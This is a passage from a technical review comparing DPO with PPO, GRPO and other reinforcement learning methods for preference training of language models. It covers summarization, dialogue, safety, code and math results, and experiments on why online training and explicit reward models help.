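They also study repeated training, in which each new policy helps to supply the responses or the reference model for the next round. Depending on the settings, the policy can oscillate indefinitely or collapse onto a few responses. The same kinds of behaviour appear in a similar analysis of DPO. Moving from offline to online data can therefore change which policy is optimal, as well as how accurately training finds it. RLHF is also affected, because when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the choice of pairs.

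Theorems of this kind are useful for disproving general claims. A single counterexample with three responses can refute the claim that DPO and RLHF always agree, or that online sampling always removes the difference. The theorems also identify quantities worth measuring in a large model, such as how accurate the explicit and implicit rewards are on responses that the current policy generates, and how far that policy has moved from the reference model.

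Developers cannot use these results to determine which case applies to a particular model. No one can list the policies that a model with billions of parameters can represent, or check whether the optimal one is among them. The results for limited data leave out constant factors, and no neural network is optimized exactly in practice. The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used reward models and policies with almost the same architecture, starting point and data, and online training still did better. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice, and finding out which one requires experiments.

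## Direct comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

Since 2023, researchers have compared the two methods directly by training copies of the same model on the same preference comparisons, one with DPO and the other with reinforcement learning, and checking which gives better answers. These studies have used open models of up to 34 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning has its clearest lead on code. On summarization and conversation, the winner varies by study, and a 2026 comparison includes several wins for DPO.

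### Summarization and the first PPO baseline

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, using an existing sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to turn them into preference pairs. They then plotted each trained policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

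A weak reward model could explain at most part of why PPO did worse than DPO, because PPO still did worse when the researchers used the classifier's own scores as its reward. With this true reward, a fully optimized PPO run would have done at least as well as DPO at the same divergence, because PPO could have reached the policy that DPO found. The PPO baseline must therefore have been poorly optimized, even though the researchers had normalized its rewards and tuned its settings.

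For summarization, both methods trained the same version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell less. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither policy had seen in training. It won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%.

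Rewording GPT-4's instructions for judging summaries changed its preference for DPO by seven points, more than the four points separating the methods on Reddit posts. In a head-to-head test, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but 47% of the time when they asked only which summary better covered the important points. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The main results use the instructions that asked for concision, and the human ratings support that choice.

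### Open conversation

The original DPO paper has no working PPO baseline for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried an existing public model trained with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a substitute, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this baseline, but that is weaker evidence than beating a well-trained PPO policy.

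Later researchers did get PPO to work on the same dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which holds about 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's replies. Three studies that used it each reached a different result.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with both PPO and DPO and found that PPO did better. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. A reward model that was not used in training gave PPO's replies an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO's and 0.532 for the starting model's. The researchers also tested iterated DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses ranked by a learned reward model. It scored 0.678, closing about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO.

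Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found almost no difference between the two methods after training on HH-RLHF, with an average over 11 benchmarks of 57.8 for DPO and 57.9 for PPO. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, separately with each method on five preference datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples, the size of the UltraFeedback dataset, and used all 20,465 examples of the smallest. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. Over all five datasets, PPO scored only 0.1 points higher than DPO in instruction following, though it scored 3.4 points higher on one benchmark in that group, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat responses.

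He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found DPO ahead of PPO on HH-RLHF. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-5.2 to compare each policy's replies with the starting model's. DPO won 84.3% of the time, GRPO 81.6% and PPO 80.9%. RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, has no value network, won 84.6%.

DPO lost its lead when He and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, was 68.7%, against 72.8% for PPO and 73.3% for GRPO. IPO, the relative of DPO that works with win rates, reached 72.4% offline, so a different loss closed most of the gap without a reward model. When the researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, DPO led again with 65.8%, against 63.2% for RLOO and 62.6% for GRPO.

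Another experiment on HH-RLHF suggests why DPO can look better in training than in use. He and colleagues tracked DPO's held-out preference accuracy, the share of unseen human comparisons that its implicit reward ranks correctly. As the policy moved away from the reference model, this accuracy kept rising, but the policy's win rate peaked and then fell. The accuracy is measured on existing responses, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy writes.

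GRPO showed no such decline over the range tested, and its learned reward rose with its win rate. But at small divergences from the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate for the same divergence. With well-chosen settings, DPO's decline was also slight. Its win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4% in the run the researchers used to compare costs.

The paper's own method, Ultra-DPO, combines offline and online training. It keeps the DPO loss on human comparisons and adds a small reinforcement learning term on fresh responses. It scores these responses with the policy's implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model or new labels. Ultra-DPO had the highest score in all three settings: 87.8% on HH-RLHF, 77.9% after training on UltraFeedback and 69.3% on HelpSteer3.

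The implicit reward is unreliable on new responses, matching GPT-5.2's preferences on only 54% to 60% of pairs, so the added term has to stay small. With a weight of 0.03, the method's win rate on HH-RLHF reached 87.8%, but with a weight of 0.10 it fell to 2.2% by the end of training.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on general conversation using the same 7,500 prompts and the same reward model. GRPO performed best overall. DPO learned from pairs that the policy had just written and the reward model had ranked, so the result favours GRPO's update rule but does not show the effect of removing the reward model. The researchers also trained every model with and without a written chain of reasoning before each answer. The reasoning helped under all three algorithms, typically by 3 to 7 points on chat benchmarks.

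### Safety

The largest gap between DPO and PPO with a learned reward is on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and measured helpfulness relative to a model released with SafeRLHF.

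| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO, after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO, after removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, after removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

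PPO outperformed DPO by a wide margin from both starting points. DPO improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, which fits the coverage argument, since the model's own responses were then more like those in the comparisons. Removing pairs with two safe responses also made the policy safer, but much less helpful, because those were the pairs in which helpfulness decided the winner.

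The paper's final benchmark lists DPO at 95.8% safe with a helpfulness of −2.86, the same figures as the run with those pairs filtered out. The helpfulness gap in that benchmark is therefore partly due to the filtering. The comparison after the extra fine-tuning but before any filtering is fairer, and PPO still leads DPO there by 28 points on safety and 6 on helpfulness.

Ivison and colleagues also report that PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but nearly all of that gap comes from one dataset. On the other four, the difference was between −0.7 and 0.6 points. Training on Chatbot Arena, a collection of volunteers' votes on chatbot replies, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. If so, PPO did better because it learned less of an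 unwanted preference, which would be a drawback when a developer wants the model to follow the comparisons closely.

### Reasoning and code

The most consistent result in Ivison and colleagues' study is PPO's advantage over DPO in coding, which averaged 2.9 points and appeared on all five datasets. Much of the gap arose because DPO sometimes made the model worse at coding. The starting model scored 45.1 on the coding benchmarks. DPO lowered that score on three datasets, to 39.0 in the case of Nectar, a synthetic preference dataset, while PPO raised it slightly on all five.

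PPO's average gain of 1.3 points in reasoning is less reliable because it comes mostly from Nectar, where PPO was 5.4 points ahead. Over the other four datasets it was only 0.3 points ahead on average, and it was behind on Chatbot Arena. The researchers noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their steps on reasoning and mathematics problems, which may explain the gain. In truthfulness, PPO was 2.5 points behind on average. The gap was largest on Nectar, at 8.0 points, whereas on UltraFeedback PPO was 2.2 points ahead.

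Xu and colleagues tested much harder programming problems and showed how sensitive PPO is to its settings. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64, then added three changes in turn. The first, advantage normalization, rescales the advantages to keep their size steady during training. The second, larger batches, makes each update less noisy. The third slowly updates the reference model as a moving average of the policy's parameters, so that the KL penalty doesn't permanently hold the policy close to its starting point.

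| PPO version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

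APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems. The percentages are the share of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests. On dialogue, the three changes made little difference, and even basic PPO scored above DPO's 0.611. On code, the result depended on them, because basic PPO more than halved the model's success rate on introductory problems.

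DPO did worse than the starting model on both APPS and CodeContests. On introductory APPS problems, iterated DPO lowered the share solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. On CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems, compared with 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterated DPO. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and often produced meaningless code. However, PPO improved results only with a large model. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it slightly lowered the share of introductory APPS problems solved, from 30.0% to 29.4%.

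These coding experiments did not use a learned reward. For APPS, PPO received 10 points when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the same tests labelled the pairs for iterated DPO. The results therefore show a weakness in how DPO learns from pairs, but they are not evidence that a separate reward model helps. Ivison and colleagues' smaller coding gains are better evidence for classic RLHF, because their PPO runs used reward models trained on the same comparisons as DPO.

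In a more recent study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that the result on math problems depends on model size and test difficulty. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 34.0% and a version of GRPO 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, but supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions also beat DPO, with 54.4%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the five methods Li compared at this size scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li attributes much of the difference on GSM8K to whether a model writes its answer in the format the grader expects.

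The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more in this study than the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO. Two other variants of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, the second because training failed. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models, so the study does not show whether GRPO would have kept its lead. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for response length, was the worst of the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best of the direct methods at 7 billion, so rankings from small models may not hold for larger ones.

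The table below gathers the main results by task. The figures from Ivison and colleagues are averages over their five datasets.

| Task and data | Study and model | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Reddit | Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-J 6B | 61% | PPO 57% | Wins against human summaries |
| Conversation, HH-RLHF | Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 30% | PPO 42% | Head-to-head wins |
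| Conversation, HH-RLHF | He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | PPO 80.9%, GRPO 81.6% | Wins against the starting model |
| Conversation, UltraFeedback | He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | PPO 72.8%, GRPO 73.3% | Length-adjusted wins |
| Conversation, HelpSteer3 | He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | RLOO 63.2%, GRPO 62.6% | Wins against the starting model |
| Safety, SafeRLHF | Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 71.8% | PPO 99.6% | Safe responses |
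| Safety, five datasets | Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 87.6 | PPO 89.8 | Benchmark average |
| Truthfulness, five datasets | Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 62.4 | PPO 59.9 | Benchmark score |
| Reasoning, five datasets | Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 48.5 | PPO 49.8 | Benchmark average |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.1% | GRPO 58.0% | Correct answers |
| Code, five datasets | Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 43.5 | PPO 46.4 | Benchmark average |
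| Code, CodeContests | Xu and colleagues, Code Llama 34B | 0.0% | PPO 22.4% | Problems solved |

### The algorithm compared with the data

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO across all benchmarks and datasets. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of data had a much larger effect. When they trained with DPO on 14 versions of popular preference datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 56.8, so training on the worst datasets lowered its score. DPO with UltraFeedback also scored higher than PPO with any of the other four datasets on which they ran both methods.

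Larger datasets weren't necessarily better. HelpSteer, with 9,270 comparisons, gave an average of 58.0, and the full HH-RLHF dataset, with 158,530, gave 58.1. The way judges expressed their preferences did make a difference. UltraFeedback includes separate scores for several aspects of each response, and choosing the winner by their average instead of by the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as PPO gained on average.

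*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is often cited as evidence that data matters more than the algorithm, but the usual figures exaggerate the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, compares an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from using PPO. The 8% is roughly how much the best preference-trained models improved on the starting model in instruction following and truthfulness, so it includes the benefit of preference training itself. The 2.5% is PPO's largest gain over DPO in mathematics. The range of scores across datasets, from 51.5 to 61.0, also overstates what most developers could gain from better data, since few would have chosen the worst dataset to begin with.

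*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and used reward scores to select examples from open preference datasets. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, outperformed larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks. By contrast, changes to the DPO loss often bring little improvement. Li trained 20 variants, including plain DPO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the plain version.

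Developers using PPO can also improve the reward model and the prompts. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Picking the best of 16 responses from the starting model improved results by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger. But after PPO training, the policy's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse, at 61.6.

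New prompts helped PPO when they closely matched the target task. PPO needs no human judgements for new prompts, so the researchers could train on questions from GSM8K's training set. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on the test questions from the starting model's 46% to 62%. DPO would have needed new ranked pairs of answers to use those questions. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture did not improve the overall average, which fell from 65.8 to 58.9 in a run on Llama 3 8B.

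### What else differed between the runs

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods start from the same model and preference data, because both depend on settings such as β and the learning rate, which researchers rarely tune equally. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's β for summarization, so their result may understate what DPO can do. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO after they worked out how to make PPO perform well. He and colleagues list 24 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, 15 for PPO and GRPO, and 100 for their own method, Ultra-DPO, which has one more coefficient to set. Ultra-DPO's lead may partly reflect that wider search.

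Random variation between runs also makes the comparison less certain. Over three runs on HH-RLHF, PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 0.5 for DPO. DPO's lead was 3.4 points, only slightly more than PPO's standard deviation. Many of the older results come from a single run of each method, which isn't enough to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

DPO and reinforcement learning also use different amounts of computation. On HH-RLHF, He and colleagues used 18.7 GPU hours for DPO, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, including reward-model training. PPO still performed worse than DPO. In studies where reinforcement learning did better, part of the gain may have come from the extra computation. Ivison and colleagues' best PPO run, for example, used a reward model five times the size of the policy. A comparison with equal computation would let DPO use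 the difference, for instance to rank fresh responses for another round of training.

The choice of judge can reverse a result. On HH-RLHF, DPO ranked ahead of PPO and GRPO with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but it scored lowest under Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that He and colleagues used only for evaluation (DPO 6.6, PPO 7.8, GRPO 8.2). Reward models may share some of their mistakes, in which case using one as a judge would favour policies trained against another. Language-model judges also have biases, including the preference for longer responses that Rafailov and colleagues found in GPT-4. Length-adjusted scores reduce that bias, but not every study uses them. Tests with checkable answers need neither kind of judge, but they cover little of what people want from a conversation.

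None of these studies trained a policy with more than 34 billion parameters, and the most recent ones used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. Their results may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers now train.

Offline DPO and PPO differ in several ways at once, so when one does better, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible. Comparing reinforcement learning with online versions of DPO removes some of these differences, because both use fresh responses and a reward model. He and colleagues found that online direct methods and reinforcement learning gave almost the same reward at each level of KL divergence. But Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO matched PPO only on safety and did much worse on helpfulness and code. This may be because their version refreshed its responses only between rounds of training, whereas He and colleagues sampled new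 ones throughout.

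## Experiments that test which part of reinforcement learning helps

Several research groups have tried to separate the effects of the reward model, the optimizer, and training on new responses generated by the policy. They usually keep the optimizer fixed and vary the responses used for training. Their experiments show a clear benefit from training on the policy's own responses. A separate reward model also seems to help, though its share of the benefit is harder to establish. There is little evidence that PPO or GRPO is a better optimizer than DPO when other conditions are equal.

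### The same optimizer with different training pairs

The equivalence theorems in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* imply that online and offline training should do equally well under ideal conditions. To find out where the equivalence fails, the researchers trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO with the same settings for every policy, so that only the training pairs differed.

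Offline DPO learned from about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on those same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. To save computation, the policy wrote all its summaries before DPO training began, so the "online" responses came from the initial policy and were not refreshed as it changed.

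With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained both versions on smaller fractions of the data.

A weak baseline is unlikely to explain online DPO's advantage, because the researchers tuned offline DPO extensively and got higher scores from it than earlier studies had. Both versions took the same number of gradient steps, so online DPO did not get more training. The researchers also ran a round of online DPO starting from the finished offline policy. This round used no new human judgements, yet it improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. To check that online training was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they measured how well the policies fitted the human comparisons, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Online training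 also scored better on this measure.

None of these runs used PPO or GRPO, so the gap cannot be due to a different optimizer.

### Rival explanations for the gap

One possible explanation, from the coverage argument, is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap, because both versions used the same loss and the same β. They also point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. However, the shared loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because DPO's loss only constrains responses in the training pairs. When the policy generated those pairs itself, the same loss constrains the kind of text it produces.

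Another possible explanation is that fresh pairs make optimization easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku puzzle makes the solution easier to find without changing it. If so, more pairs should help more. The researchers had the policy summarize additional posts and the reward model rank the results, which nearly tripled the size of the training set. The win rate barely changed. This makes the explanation less likely, though the first batch could already have provided all the benefit that redundant pairs can give.

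Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which is evidence against the idea that the reward model needs varied data to be useful.

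In the same experiment, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model now only roughly matched offline DPO. The researchers expected this, because the online version amounted to relabelling the same model's summaries with a less reliable judge. But most of the original gap disappeared once the offline pairs came from the policy's own starting point. Much of the 10 to 12 points may therefore reflect where the summaries came from.

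The researchers also considered whether reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a simpler implicit reward that leaves out the reference model. The explicit model fitted held-out human comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward fitted them worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. So the explicit reward model was better at judging new responses, but it was already better on familiar ones, and that advantage needs a separate explanation.

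### Judging as an easier task than writing

The researchers favor the explanation that a good reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. If so, reinforcement learning would search a smaller set of policies, those that are optimal for some simple reward.

Suppose there are ten posts, each with one short and one long summary, and a policy chooses one summary for each post. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such policies. People have compared the summaries of three posts and preferred the short one each time, which leaves 128 policies that agree with the data. If the reward model can learn only "shorter is better" or "longer is better", it learns the first, and only one of the 128 policies is optimal under that reward.

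A real reward model can express far more than two rules. The hypothesis assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, even when they could represent complicated ones. A policy network might also learn the length rule in this small example. But for a full summary, it has to learn what the rule implies for every word, including how each choice affects the words that follow. The paper proves that the two-stage method returns the best-fitting policy for the comparisons out of all policies that are optimal for a simple reward, provided the search for a policy is exact and certain other conditions hold.

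There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger model brought no clear improvement.

The hypothesis also predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways.

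The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. These come close to single-token responses, for which a policy could be computed directly from the rewards without anticipating later text. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online DPO then raised the offline DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 point.

They then made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To apply it exactly, a reward model would have to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knew it could copy it out. With this reward, online DPO did no better than offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

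Both predictions held, but each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the offline pairs cover more of what the policy might write. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most probable answer. The 25 attempts at a two-word summary therefore probably contained many duplicates, leaving the reward model few different summaries to choose between.

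A simpler possible explanation for the ROUGE-L result is that the reward model was inaccurate. It had no access to the reference summaries, and an inaccurate reward model gives little useful guidance, whatever the cause of its errors. The offline pairs in this test also came from the fine-tuned model, so offline DPO already had the benefit of familiar responses. The source of the pairs cannot fully explain the result, because online training still helped when GPT-4o ranked the fine-tuned model's summaries.

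If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also close with enough human comparisons. It showed no sign of closing over the amounts tested, and the researchers suggest that even the full dataset is much too small. They may be right, but then this result is not evidence for the hypothesis. A cleaner test would vary how hard the responses are to judge while holding constant their length, their coverage and the reward model's accuracy.

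### Why explicit reward models rank responses better

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge a common version of the judging argument, which is that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses poorly because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them.

A policy can provably recognize good responses without being able to write them. The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model, however improbable it was under the reference model. A policy can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct responses more than exp(δ/β) times as probable overall. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, a policy that judges perfectly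 may still write one less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient general method for finding one. The researchers trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new pairs, the implicit reward model scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit one did so 98.0% of the time. Yet the policy that defines the implicit reward did not generate a single correct route, even for networks in its training data.

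Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are usually weaker because they depend on particular tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, where two wordings of the same idea can be close together. An implicit reward adds up token probabilities, so raising it for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

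To test this, they trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models were usually more accurate on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

These results show that DPO's implicit reward is not necessarily at a disadvantage when judging is much easier than writing, so the relative difficulty of the two tasks is not enough to predict when a separate reward model will help. The results do not refute the hypothesis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which is mainly about how many comparisons each model needs.

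### Responses from the current policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) give more importance to the policy's own responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the optimizer was again the same. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes.

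A preference model with 11 billion parameters took the place of human judges, relabelling all the comparisons and later evaluating the policies. Online training had no direct access to this model and instead used a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the relabelled data. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better. It also reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

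They then saved every pair that an online run had produced, along with the smaller preference model's labels, and used the collection as an offline dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, most of online training's advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs performed almost as well as online training.

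This result is hard to explain by coverage alone or by the reward model alone, because the shuffled dataset contained the same responses and labels as the online run. But the policy no longer learned from each response at the stage of training when it was likely to write it. The timing did not have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, even though those responses were better written. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better. For a developer who can collect only one batch of comparisons, this suggests having people judge responses from the model about to be trained.

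Tang and colleagues also found that the separate preference models predicted which response would win more accurately than the policies did. The preference models' accuracy on the training data was between 70% and 90%, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. This may be partly because the preference models read both responses together. Among the offline policies, however, the more accurate ones did not write better responses. The online policies' accuracy on the original dataset was often below 50%, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Making DPO's implicit reward more accurate is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself. The accuracy of the separate preference model still matters, because online training depends on its labels.

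The importance of timing may also depend on the loss and the size of the model. With a loss that imitates the winning response, training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. The researchers also tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks tested at these sizes, larger policies made better use of the shuffled pairs, though the gap between online training and ordinary offline training closed more slowly.

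The two studies started from different baselines, which helps explain their different results. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the human comparisons involved summaries from many models, so even one batch of the policy's own summaries was a large change. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their starting model on both responses in every pair, so their offline data already resembled the model's output. The advantage they measured came mostly from continuing to collect responses as the policy changed.

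*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests when sampling from the current policy helps most, using experiments that range from small artificial problems to training language models on UltraFeedback. It helped most when the reference model rarely wrote the responses with the highest rewards. Suppose a model usually writes summaries of 50 words, but people prefer 15. A fixed sample of its summaries will contain few close to 15 words. An online policy can first learn to write 40-word summaries, then find shorter ones among its new samples. If the best responses are already common, offline training on good examples may be enough.

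Tajwar and colleagues separate two useful features of preference training: training on fresh responses from the model, and lowering the probability of poor responses as well as raising that of good ones. Each feature improved on simply imitating preferred responses, and the two worked better together. PPO and online DPO have both features. Offline DPO has only the second, but on this account it can add the first without changing its loss.

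### How often to collect new responses

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of refreshing the responses at different intervals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and general instructions. A program compared the model's final answer to each mathematics problem with the known one. The instructions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to them.

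| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
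| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first three columns give the percentage of mathematics problems solved by models trained on mathematics. The last two give scores on general requests for models trained on WildChat. GPT-4o judged these responses, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length.

Offline DPO in this study learned from responses that the starting model had written and that the same program or reward model had judged. Its gap to online DPO therefore comes mainly from refreshing the responses during training, which added 5 points on MATH500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Some of this gain may instead come from the reference model, which the researchers also updated in some runs, allowing the policy to move further from its starting point.

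On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing after every step. On general requests, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable. The researchers used only 1,000 prompts for general requests, so the policy saw each one about three times in 100 steps.

Switching from online DPO to GRPO made much less difference than moving from offline to online training. On mathematics, the two methods were within the margin of error. On general requests, online DPO was 3.7 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 behind on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO was ahead on both. Changing the DPO loss to compare every correct response with every incorrect one made no substantial difference on mathematics, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to that version.

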